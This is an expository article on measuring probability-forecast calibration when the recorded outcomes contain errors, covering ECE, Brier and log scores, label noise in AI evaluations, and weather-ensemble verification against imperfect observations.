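# Measuring forecaster calibration when the true outcome is uncertain

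## Calibration, scores and the gap between what happened and what was recorded

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 10% chance that a bill becomes law this year. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, the events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Atmospheric scientists developed much of the method for checking this, and machine-learning researchers now use it on AI models that forecast world events or state how sure they are of their own answers. The check compares forecasts with a record of what happened. Such records contain errors, which affect the measured calibration.

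### Checking calibration

Only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% can be completely right or completely wrong, as Ebert (2007) notes in *Verification of Probability Forecasts*, a set of lecture slides from Australia's weather bureau. If a forecaster gives rain a 10% chance and it rains, the forecast may still have been sound, because unlikely things do happen. Calibration is therefore checked on groups of forecasts. For example, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) write in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that out of 100 predictions a model makes with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Let X = 1 if the event happened and X = 0 if it did not. A forecaster is calibrated if P(X = 1 | forecast = p) = p for every p. When a model rates its own answers, the event is that the answer is right. Meteorologists call the same property reliability. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in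 *Verification*, use the two words interchangeably and rank the property as the most fundamental aspect of a probability forecast's skill.

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram. The scorer groups forecasts by stated probability, works out how often the event happened in each group, and plots that frequency against the probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the stated probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low.

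Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives an example small enough to work by hand. A forecaster who uses only five probabilities makes 64 forecasts, and 30 of the events happen.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% | 25 points |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 18.75% | 6.25 points |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 5 points |
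| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% | 0 points |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 12.5 points |

Events in the 75% row happened exactly 75% of the time. In the 50% row, nine of twenty events happened, a result that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get quite often. Chance can't explain the two ends of the table, where two events forecast as impossible happened and one forecast as certain did not.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the distances in the last column, weighting each row by its number of forecasts: (8 × 0.25 + 16 × 0.0625 + 20 × 0.05 + 12 × 0 + 8 × 0.125) / 64 = 5/64, or about 0.078. On average, this forecaster's probabilities are off by roughly eight percentage points. Forecasts that can take any value must first be grouped into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Guo and colleagues made ECE their main measure, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, still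 describes it as the measure scientific papers commonly report.

ECE has two known weaknesses. The first is that it depends on the choice of bins. When *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ECE differed by up to about 13% between ten bins and twenty. The model's stated confidences cluster at a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's boundary moves a large share of the answers. The second, more serious weakness is that a model that provides no information can minimize ECE, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. Somebody who had stated 30/64, about 47%, for every event in Kolassa's table would have an ECE of exactly zero without indicating which events to expect. Calibration is only part of what makes a forecaster good. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes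 the goal as the sharpest possible forecasts, meaning the most concentrated ones, that are still calibrated.

### Scores that pay for honesty

A scoring rule assigns each forecast a number once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery write the condition as S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the expected score for issuing forecast P when outcomes follow Q. Higher scores are better in their convention, but for the two scores that matter most for yes/no events, lower is usually better.

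The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome X, (p − X)², averaged over all forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it. The score is strictly proper. If the event's probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q.

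If the penalty is the plain distance |p − X| instead of its square, a forecaster can lower the expected penalty by exaggerating. For example, one who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 90% scores 0.105 if the event happens and 2.303 if it does not. The log score too is strictly proper, but it penalizes misplaced certainty far more heavily. Bröcker and Smith (2006) call it the ignorance score in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* and point out that it becomes infinite when an event happens to which the forecaster gave zero probability. Kolassa's forecaster did this twice, so the log score is infinite, while the Brier score is an unremarkable 0.199.

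Whether 0.199 is any good depends on how hard the events were to predict. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that help to answer this:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that all three terms can be found by comparing Brier scores. Replacing each stated probability in Kolassa's table with the frequency in its row, so that 0% becomes 25%, 100% becomes 87.5%, and so on, lowers the score from 0.199 to 0.188. The drop, 0.012 before rounding, is the reliability term, which measures miscalibration. Despite its name, a *low* reliability term means a reliable forecaster. A constant forecast of 47% scores 0.249, which is the uncertainty term. The difference between 0.249 and 0.188, about 0.061, is the resolution term, which measures how much the forecaster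 gains by sorting likelier events from less likely ones. It is unrelated to resolving a forecasting question, which means deciding how it turned out.

Zhu and Ebert note that a statistician can repair poor reliability afterwards by relabelling the probabilities, but that relabelling cannot improve resolution. The uncertainty term depends only on how variable the events are, and it can outweigh the other terms. Ebert's slides contain a year of real rain forecasts for Tampere, Finland, covering 346 days, 81 of them wet. The forecasts ran too high (of the 34 days with a 70% chance, 16 were wet), and their Brier score was 0.1445. The score for heavy rain alone was much lower, at 0.037, mostly because heavy rain is rare, which reduces the uncertainty term from 0.179 to 0.054. So a lower Brier score on a different set of questions is weak evidence of a better forecaster.

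### Truth and record

Every figure above depends on someone or something counting the events that happened. In Ebert's Tampere data, the lowest rainfall category ends at 0.2 mm, so a gauge that reads 0.1 mm low can record a wet day as dry.

The truth, X, is what actually happened, which the scorer may never see directly. The scorer uses the record, Y, which is the outcome as given by an instrument, dataset, judge, market or answer key. Any difference between X and Y is record error, called observation error in weather papers and label noise in machine-learning papers.

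The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international panel on how to grade weather forecasts, acknowledges that "rightly or wrongly" most verification ignores errors in the observations. It considers this tolerable when those errors are much smaller than the forecast's own, and adds that even poor data can show which of two forecasting methods is better. The condition becomes harder to meet as forecasts improve, because forecast errors shrink while observation errors may not. The claim about comparing methods is true often enough to be useful, but exceptions are easy to construct.

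For yes/no events, let a be the chance that the record is yes when the truth is no, and b the chance that it is yes when the truth is yes. The gap, b − a, measures how informative the record is about the truth. It is 1 for a perfect record, where a = 0 and b = 1, and 0 for a useless one, where a yes is equally likely whatever happened.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of 1,000 events, and 900 of them happen. The people who compile the outcomes record 5% of them wrongly, whether or not the event happened. They write down yes for 855 of the 900 events that happened (b = 0.95) and for 5 of the 100 that did not (a = 0.05), 860 in total. In general, the recorded frequency is a + (b − a) times the true frequency. A reliability diagram drawn from this record would show that 86% of the events given a 90% chance happened, which would make the forecaster look overconfident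 by four percentage points despite being calibrated.

Proper scoring rules do not correct for errors in the record. If a rival forecaster says 86% for all 1,000 events, the first forecaster has the better Brier score against the truth (0.0900 to 0.0916), but the rival has the better score against the record (0.1204 to 0.1220). Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, states the general result that when observations contain errors, proper scoring rules favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. Ferro adds that changes in the quality of the observations over the years can mask real gains or losses in the forecaster's performance. The log score has the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) proves that when a record flips each outcome with the same fixed probability, reporting the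 true probability is no longer the best strategy.

Flawed scoring can also make the forecasts worse. If the first forecaster trusts the diagram and starts saying 86%, the record will show perfect calibration, but the forecasts will be worse than before. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of the same effect in machine learning, where adjusting a model to match its human labelers can worsen its calibration against the true labels.

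Errors in the record can also make a forecaster look better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of 1,000 events, and only 850 happen. If the record catches all 850 and wrongly adds 50 of the other 150, it shows 900, and the overconfident forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. *Accounting for Observational Uncertainty in Forecast Verification* concludes more generally that ignoring uncertainty in observations can lead to overestimates or underestimates of skill, depending on the kind of noise. Before judging a forecaster, in meteorology or in AI, we therefore need to know whether the score compares the forecasts with the truth or with the record.

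### Five ways an outcome can be uncertain

The remedy depends on why the record and the truth differ. The simplest reason is random measurement error. For example, a thermometer at Heathrow might read 20.3 degrees when the air is at 20.0, and read too low on another day. Bröcker and Smith treat such a reading as the true value plus noise whose distribution the scorer knows. Noise in the readings also affects the tools used to evaluate forecasts of quantities like temperature, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the rank histogram.

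Records of yes/no events can be wrong, and *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* gives tornado spotting and pilots' reports of ice on their aircraft as examples. A tornado that crosses empty farmland at night may go unrecorded, but observers less often report a tornado that didn't happen. So b can be well below 1 while a stays near 0, unlike in the example above, where both error rates were 5%. The paper's correction needs error rates from better data or expert opinion, and for many kinds of event neither is available.

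Records of the same event sometimes conflict. Suppose a question asks whether a war will kill more than 1,000 people in a year, and one dataset counts 1,040 deaths while another counts 960. Neither team necessarily made a mistake, since they may define combat deaths differently. The scorer's choice of dataset then determines whether the question resolves as yes or no.

A source can contradict its own earlier record. Suppose a statistics office reports that the economy shrank by 0.1% last quarter, then a year later revises the figure to growth of 0.1%. A forecaster who gave a contraction a 20% chance scores poorly against the first figure and well against the second. The wording of the question determines which figure to use. If it asked about the first published estimate, that estimate is the true outcome, but if it asked whether the economy shrank, the first estimate recorded the outcome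 incorrectly.

The hardest case is when competent judges disagree about the same thing. Suppose ten careful readers judge whether an online comment is abusive and split six to four. The usual practice is to record the majority answer, yes. A model that gives each of a hundred such comments a 60% chance of being abusive matches the readers exactly, but it looks badly underconfident because the record shows a hundred yeses. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues that majority-vote labels are the wrong calibration target whenever judges are divided, and uses the distribution of their answers instead. The error rates a and b help little with such comments because they assume a true yes or no that a more careful record would have captured, and there may not be one.

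## How wrong outcomes distort measured calibration

For events that either happened or didn't, the error rates a and b are enough to work out what a reliability diagram will show.

Among the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives the probability p, the true frequency is p, so the recorded frequency is

bp + a(1 − p) = a + (b − a)p

This is a straight line when plotted against p, starting at height a, where the forecast is 0%, and ending at height b, where the forecast is 100%. It coincides with the diagonal only if the record is perfect. The formula assumes that once we know whether an event happened, the chance that the record is wrong does not depend on the forecast. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* makes the same assumption. This strong assumption fails when the errors fall mostly on borderline cases.

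### Random flips look like overconfidence

If the record flips a fixed share η of outcomes, whichever way they went, then a = η and b = 1 − η. The line then has slope 1 − 2η and crosses the diagonal at 50%. The middle column below uses a flip rate of 5%, the top of the 1–5% range that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites for one automated system that resolves forecasting questions. The last column is for a record that misses a fifth of the events and has no false positives.

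| Forecast (calibrated) | Recorded frequency, 5% of outcomes flipped | Recorded frequency, 20% of events missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 86% | 72% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 79.2% |

If 5% of outcomes, chosen at random, are recorded incorrectly, a calibrated forecaster looks overconfident because high forecasts appear too high and low forecasts too low. No forecast above 95% can look calibrated, because the expected recorded frequency never exceeds 95%. When a calibrated forecaster says 99%, the forecast appears to miss 5.9% of the time instead of 1%, and about five in six of those misses are recording errors.

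The distance between the forecast and the recorded frequency is η × |2p − 1|, so it grows as forecasts move away from 50%. If the forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, |2p − 1| averages one half, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a measured ECE of half the flip rate, or 2.5 points in this example. Among calibrated forecasters, the better informed have a higher measured ECE because their forecasts are further from 50%. Someone who knows every outcome in advance, and says only 0% or 100%, has a measured ECE of 5 points, while someone who says 50% about a series of coin tosses has a measured ECE of 0.

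Real miscalibration mixes with the false kind. If a share m of the events given probability p actually happen, the recorded frequency minus the forecast is

(1 − 2η)(m − p) + η(1 − 2p)

Random flips in the recorded outcomes exaggerate overconfidence and hide underconfidence. They shrink the real calibration error slightly and add a spurious one, which is −4 points at a forecast of 90% and a flip rate of 5%. If events forecast at 90% happen 80% of the time, the forecaster is overconfident by 10 points but appears overconfident by 13. If they happen 98% of the time, the forecaster is underconfident by 8 points but appears underconfident by only 3.2.

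### Missed events look like overforecasting

Errors that run in one direction produce a different pattern. If tornado spotters miss a fifth of all tornadoes and never report a false one, then a = 0, b = 0.8 and the recorded frequency is 0.8p. Every point on the diagram falls below the diagonal, so a calibrated forecaster seems to overstate the chance of a tornado at every level. Evenly spread forecasts have an ECE of 10 points. If a weather service responded by cutting all its probabilities by a fifth, its forecasts would understate the true chance of a tornado.

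The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) states that noise in the outcomes generally favours less certain forecasts. This is true when outcomes are flipped at random, but missed events can favour more certain forecasts. For example, because the spotters miss some events, a forecast of 8% scores better on their record than the correct forecast of 10%, even though 8% is more certain.

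False positives in the outcome record matter most when events are rare. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and the record always shows it when it happens but also shows it on 1% of the occasions when it doesn't. The recorded frequency is then 1.99%. Although the record is right 99% of the time, a calibrated forecaster who says 1% seems to have underestimated the risk by about half.

Errors in the answer key of a multiple-choice test affect measured calibration much as missed events do. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) considers a key that, with probability ε, replaces the correct answer with a random one of the others. A correct answer is then marked right with probability 1 − ε. An incorrect answer is marked right only if the key lists that same answer, which has probability ε/(k − 1) when there are k options. With ten options and ε = 5%, the probability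 of being marked right is b = 0.95 for a correct answer and a ≈ 0.006 for an incorrect one. A calibrated model therefore looks overconfident at every confidence above 10%, the success rate of a random guess.

### A hedger can beat an honest forecaster

A forecaster who hedges gains a larger scoring advantage when more outcomes are recorded wrongly. Suppose each of a set of events has a 95% chance of happening, and 10% of the outcomes are recorded wrongly. The recorded frequency is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 86%. An honest forecaster who says 95% has an expected Brier score against the record of (0.95 − 0.86)² + 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1285. A rival who says 86% removes the squared term and gets a better (lower) score of 0.1204.

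| Expected Brier score | Honest forecaster (95%) | Hedger (86%) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the truth | 0.0475 | 0.0556 |
| Against a record with 10% flips | 0.1285 | 0.1204 |
| Against a record with 2% flips | 0.0637 | 0.0686 |

The hedger can beat the honest forecaster without knowing the flip rate. The score against the record depends only on how far a forecast lies from 86%, so any forecast between 77% and 95% beats the honest one. A forecaster who says 77% ties with the honest forecaster, despite a much worse score against the truth (0.0799). A noisy record can still separate forecasters who differ widely. Someone who says 50%, for example, scores 0.25, which is far worse than the honest forecaster's score. When forecasters are close, even a modest flip rate can decide which of them scores better. In this example, the hedger overtakes the honest forecaster once the flip rate passes 5%.

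The table also contains a false trend. Suppose the organisers of a forecasting contest start checking outcomes more carefully, and the flip rate falls from 10% to 2%. The honest forecaster's score improves from 0.1285 to 0.0637, about half its original value, even though the forecasts have not changed.

Wrong outcomes can also hide real improvement. A calibrated forecaster might sort events into 90% and 10% groups one year and, with better information, into 95% and 5% groups the next. Scored against the true outcomes, the forecaster's Brier score improves from 0.0900 to 0.0475. But if the flip rate rises from 2% to 10% over the same period, the recorded score worsens from 0.1028 to 0.1285. Ferro describes both failures in general terms and proposes corrected scores. Scoring rival forecasters on the same questions protects a comparison against false trends, but it can still favor the worse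 forecaster, as it did when the hedger outscored the honest forecaster.

Wrong outcomes worsen the Brier score mainly through its resolution term. For evenly spread, calibrated forecasts, a flip rate η of 5% raises the Brier score from 0.1667 to 0.1833. Murphy's reliability term accounts for only 0.0008 of the increase. Nearly all the rest comes from the resolution term, which falls from 0.0833 to 0.0675 because the flips multiply it by (1 − 2η)², or 0.81. A forecaster graded on a record with wrong outcomes therefore looks slightly miscalibrated and considerably less able to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

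### The log score and the reward for clamping

A single wrongly recorded outcome can add at most 1 to a forecaster's total Brier score, but it adds 6.9 to the total log score if the forecaster gave the true outcome a probability of 99.9%. If 5% of outcomes are flipped, a calibrated forecaster who says 99% has an expected log score of 0.281, while a calibrated forecaster who says 99.99% knows more but has a worse expected score of 0.461. Against the true outcomes, their expected scores would be 0.056 and 0.001.

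Wrong outcomes may matter less if near-certain questions are rare or the record is seldom wrong about them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* addresses the first possibility with a model in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so extreme ones are uncommon, and the record flips each outcome with probability η.

If a forecaster always reports the true probability p and each outcome is recorded wrongly with probability η, the record shows yes with probability A = η + (1 − 2η)p. The expected log score on that question is then −[A log p + (1 − A) log(1 − p)]. Averaged uniformly over p from 0 to 1, this score is ½ + η, compared with ½ for a perfect record.

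Now take a forecaster who knows the same probabilities but never reports anything below some floor t or above 1 − t. This is called clamping. The average score becomes

½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − log(1 − t)

Its derivative with respect to t is −(1 + 2η) + 1/(1 − t). At t = 0 this equals −2η, so a small clamp always improves the score. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best clamp, t = 2η/(1 + 2η), which gains 2η − log(1 + 2η) over the honest forecaster. The gain is positive for any flip rate between 0 and ½.

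At η = 0.05, the best clamp limits forecasts to between 9.1% and 90.9%, so the forecaster reports 90.9% even for events that are practically certain. The gain is about 0.0047.

| Forecaster, with evenly spread true probabilities and 5% flips | Expected log score, record | Expected log score, truth |
|---|---|---|
| Reports p | 0.5500 | 0.5000 |
| Clamps p to between 9.1% and 90.9% | 0.5453 | 0.5044 |
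| Reports 0.05 + 0.9p | 0.5431 | 0.5048 |

The last row shows a forecaster who reports the chance that the *record* will show yes. This is the best possible strategy against the record, and clamping gains about two-thirds as much. The three forecasters rank in the opposite order when scored against the truth.

The gain from clamping is under 1% of the score because it shrinks roughly with the square of the flip rate η (it is close to 2η² when η is small). But at a 5% flip rate, any clamp up to about 17% scores better than honest forecasts, so a forecaster who only suspects that the record contains errors can benefit from clamping without knowing which outcomes are wrong.

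### What exactly fails

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* says that label noise makes scoring rules "not strictly proper". This is true only for forecasts of the true outcome. If the recorded frequency is r = a + (b − a)p, the expected Brier score against the record for reporting q is (q − r)² + r(1 − r), which is lowest at q = r. Someone forecasting the record therefore does best by reporting their honest probability of what it will show, so the score is still strictly proper for the record. It is no longer proper for the truth, because the best report is r rather than the event's probability, p. The two are equal only where the line for r crosses the diagonal, which for random flips is at 50%.

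Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, define properness relative to the distribution of the data used for scoring. Because this differs from the distribution of the truth, a perfect forecast of the truth can score worse than another forecast. They add that a scorer can select the wrong forecast when the ranking depends on which reference is used.

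Which of the two probabilities to use depends on the purpose. Someone betting on how a question will resolve should forecast r, while someone deciding whether to evacuate a town needs p.

### Why more questions do not help

More data reduces the effect of chance but not the error from wrong outcomes. Suppose a calibrated forecaster makes 100 forecasts of 90%, and 5% of the outcomes are recorded incorrectly. The recorded frequency will be around 86%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the four-point shortfall could easily be mistaken for chance. With 10,000 such forecasts, the standard error is 0.35 points, and the shortfall is more than ten times as large. A statistical test would then almost certainly reject calibration, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. As *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* notes, the law of large numbers makes the accuracy measured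 on corrupted labels converge to its own average. In this example, that average is 86% instead of the correct 90%.

Asking more people about each outcome can help, depending on how the scorer combines their answers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* proves that any fixed rule for combining them, such as an average or a majority vote, produces another straight line with its own a and b. The bias disappears at every forecast level only if the combined record has a = 0 and b = 1.

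The paper's simulations use three annotators who wrongly say yes 8%, 13% and 18% of the time, and wrongly say no 16%, 11% and 6% of the time. Averaging their answers averages their error rates, so a = 0.13 and b = 0.89, and events with a 90% chance appear to happen 81% of the time. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two annotators err, which cuts the error rates to about 4% and 3% and raises the recorded frequency to nearly 88%. Voting helps this much because the simulated annotators make their mistakes independently. If all three relied on the same mistaken news article, a majority vote would be no more accurate than one annotator.

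### Errors on close and hard questions

Outcomes are recorded incorrectly more often for some questions than for others, so a constant error rate is a convenient simplification. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) separates errors that depend only on the true category from errors that depend on the individual case, and gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one. The effect on measured calibration depends on whether the questions whose outcomes are hard to record are also hard to forecast.

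Outcome errors are often concentrated in close cases, where they distort measured calibration less. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether tomorrow's temperature will exceed 30 degrees, using a calibrated bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the thermometer's random error has a standard deviation of 1 degree. When the forecast is centred on 30, giving a 50% chance, the thermometer records the wrong outcome about 15% of the time. These errors barely change the recorded frequency, because wrong yeses and wrong noes cancel. When the forecast is 99%, the temperature is usually well above 30, so errors are rare and the recorded frequency is 98.1%. If 5% of outcomes were flipped regardless of the temperature, it would be 94.1%.

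If such forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the thermometer gives the wrong outcome on 10.8% of days, but the forecaster's ECE is only 1.8 points. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, the ECE would be 5.4 points.

The thermometer also violates the formula's assumption that a is the same for every forecast. If the forecast was 99% and the day stayed below 30 degrees, it was probably only just below, so the thermometer has about a 29% chance of reading above 30. After a 50% forecast, the chance of the same mistake is about 15%. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) makes the general point that when a yes/no event comes from applying a threshold to a continuous quantity, the forecast and the record are generally not independent given the truth. A scorer who measured the overall error rate and applied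 it to every forecast would overcorrect.

Wrongly recorded outcomes distort measured calibration more when they fall on confident forecasts. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and asked each model how sure it was of its answers. Automatic matching against the answer key marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Claude's wrong. The researchers checked these by hand and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were correct. In one case, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight. After the researchers corrected these marks and removed one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude, and both models looked substantially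 better calibrated.

About a quarter of the apparent mistakes in this small sample were not mistakes. The researchers inspected only answers marked wrong, so their audit could raise a model's accuracy but never lower it, and any wrong answers marked correct are still in the data. When a confident, correct answer is marked wrong, it looks just like overconfidence. This problem grows as models improve, because real mistakes become rarer while the errors in the answer key remain.

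## Weather ensembles checked against imperfect observations

Many weather forecasts get their probabilities from an ensemble, a set of model runs that start from slightly different estimates of the current weather. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences at the start grow, and the spread of the runs a few days ahead shows how uncertain the forecast is. In the early 2000s the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used an ensemble of 51 members, with a control run from its best estimate of the current weather and 50 runs from altered versions of that estimate. If it rains in Paris on Thursday in 15 of the 51 runs, the forecast chance of rain is about 30%.

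### Ranks and the CRPS

If an ensemble is calibrated, the truth behaves like one more member. Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2007), in *On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction*, describe most tests of ensembles as tests of this hypothesis. The rank histogram is the most direct of them. The scorer sorts the members from lowest to highest, notes where the observation falls among them, and repeats this for many forecasts. With 51 members there are 52 possible positions, which are equally likely if the ensemble is calibrated. Forecasters call an observation outside the members' range an outlier, and outliers should therefore occur in 2 cases out of 52, or 3.8%.

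If the ensemble members are too close together, the observation falls outside their range too often, and the rank histogram is U-shaped. If they are too far apart, the observation falls in the middle ranks too often, and the histogram is dome-shaped. A histogram that slopes to one side indicates bias, such as forecasts that are always too cold.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the whole ensemble against the observed number. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for N members x₁, …, x_N and an observation x:

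CRPS = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − x| − (1/2N²) ΣΣ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term of the CRPS is the members' average distance from the observation, and the second lowers the score when the members are more spread out. For members at 18, 20 and 22 degrees and an observation of 21, the score is 1.667 − 0.889 = 0.778. With a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. The CRPS also equals the Brier score for the event "no warmer than y", integrated over all thresholds y, so it is proper and lower is better.

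### Noisy readings look like too little spread

Suppose the ensemble members and the truth come from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation s, and the instrument adds random error with standard deviation o. The readings then have a standard deviation of √(s² + o²), which is larger than the ensemble's, so a perfect forecast appears to have too little spread. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) illustrates the effect with a normal distribution of this kind.

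| Instrument error compared with ensemble spread | Readings outside a 51-member ensemble | Recorded frequency of events forecast at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 90% |
| Half as large | about 6% | 87% |
| Equal | about 13% | 82% |
| Twice as large | about 32% | 72% |

The ensemble is perfectly calibrated in every row. The problem is worst for forecasts a day or two ahead, when the members have not had time to spread out. In *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002) note that ECMWF's one-day forecast of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, was already about as accurate as the weather balloons that measured it.

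To study the effect in isolation, they simulated an artificial atmosphere in which they knew the truth. They used the Lorenz model, three equations from 1963 whose solutions are chaotic. For each case they picked a random state as the truth and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to get the forecaster's best estimate, the control. They then added more noise to the control to start each of the 50 members. If the noise has the same standard deviation in both steps, the ensemble has exactly the right spread. They ran the truth, the control and the members forward by 2,000 time steps and compared how far each ended from the model's origin. They could also add an observation error of 0.02 to the truth.

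They did this 60,000 times in each of twelve experiments. One experiment used pure random numbers for both forecasts and observations, and its rank histogram was nearly flat although the forecasts had no skill. The other eleven varied the starting spread, the error in the observations and whether the researchers added matching noise to the finished forecasts:

| Starting spread | Exact observations | Noisy observations | Noisy observations, noise added to members | Exact observations, noise added to members |
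|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | flat | U-shaped | flat | not run |
| A quarter of the correct size | U-shaped | U-shaped | U-shaped | U-shaped with a central dome |
| Four times the correct size | dome | dome with raised ends | dome | dome |

In the top row, observation noise alone turned a flat histogram into a strongly U-shaped one. An ensemble with a quarter of the correct spread, checked against exact observations, produced a very similar histogram, and Saetra and colleagues concluded that the histogram could hardly be used to tell the two causes apart. Adding noise to the members, of the same size as the observation noise, restored the flat shape.

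### Why reliability diagrams changed less

The researchers also drew reliability diagrams for the event that the final state was further from the origin than average. Observation noise barely changed the diagrams, but the wrong starting spread changed them clearly. With too little spread, events that the ensemble gave a low probability happened more often than forecast, and events it gave a high probability happened less often.

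The two tools respond differently because a rank depends on the gaps between neighbouring members, which can be tiny with 51 members. If all the members agree to within 0.01, an observation error of 0.02 will usually put the reading outside the ensemble. The histogram counts that as an outlier, the same as a miss a hundred times as large.

A reliability diagram depends only on which side of a threshold the reading falls, so small errors matter only near the threshold, as in the earlier thermometer example. With the correct spread and exact observations, 55,646 of the 60,000 forecasts (93%) fell in the lowest or highest probability class, and in most of those cases a small error could not change the outcome. The forecasts in between came mainly from widely scattered ensembles, which are more likely to straddle the threshold, and there the observation error was small compared with the spread.

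This protection depends on the spread varying a lot from case to case, as it does in the Lorenz model. If the instrument error were as large as the spread in every case, events forecast at 90% would be recorded only 82% of the time, as in the first table. A reliability diagram is safer than a rank histogram when observations are noisy, but it can still be misleading.

### Ocean waves and an AI ensemble

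Saetra and colleagues then examined ECMWF's real forecasts of ocean waves, using almost three years of readings from buoys and platforms off North America and the British Isles. In the three-day forecasts, more than 25% of the measured wave heights fell outside the ensemble's range, compared with an expected 3.8%. For the peak period, the time between the most energetic waves, more than 35% did. In the ten-day forecasts, about 15% of wave heights still fell outside the range.

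The researchers used Saleh Abdalla's estimate that the error in measured wave height is about 12% of the height, and added random noise of that size to every ensemble member. The share of outliers fell below 10% at every forecast range and no longer depended on the range. This fits the explanation that measurement error was producing outliers, since a fixed error should produce the most when the ensemble is narrowest. For the peak period they assumed an error of one second, partly because the stations rounded their readings to whole seconds, and the share fell to about 10%. They saw a similar improvement when they scored forecasts of the 500 hPa height against an analysis instead of instrument readings.

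Outliers were still more than twice as common as they should have been, so the ensemble probably did have too little spread. But the shortfall was much smaller than the raw histogram suggested, and other researchers had based their complaints about ECMWF's ensemble on such histograms. The size of the remaining shortfall depends on the 12% figure, which was an estimate.

In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) turned Aardvark Weather, an AI model that forecasts directly from raw observations, into a 49-member ensemble and scored it against ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather. The ratio of the ensemble's spread to the error of its mean, which should be about 1, averaged 1.03 one day ahead and 0.93 ten days ahead. Independent errors in ERA5 would lower this ratio, because they raise the measured error but not the spread. At ten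 days, forecast errors are so large that errors in ERA5 probably explain little of the shortfall.

### Change the forecast or change the observation

The perturbed-ensemble method adds noise to the members, which turns a forecast of the truth into a forecast of what the instrument will read, so it can be properly compared with a reading. Candille and Talagrand (2008), in *Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems*, compared it with their own observational-probability method, which leaves the forecast alone and replaces each observation with a probability distribution. If a thermometer with a 1-degree error reads 30.5, their method records a 69% chance that the temperature was above 30 degrees instead of a definite yes, and the Brier score becomes (p − 0.69)². The CRPS and the reliability diagram also work with such outcomes, but the rank histogram does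 not, because a distribution has no single rank.

The earlier thermometer example, with a forecast spread of 2 degrees and an instrument error of 1 degree, shows how the two methods affect calibration. Suppose a calibrated ensemble is centred at 32.56 degrees, so it gives a 90% chance of exceeding the 30-degree threshold.

- The truth exceeds 30 degrees on 90% of such days, but the thermometer reads above 30 on only 87% of them.
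- After the scorer adds 1 degree of noise to the members, the forecast becomes 87%, which matches the readings.
- If the scorer instead turns each reading into a probability, those probabilities average 85%, while the forecast is still 90%.

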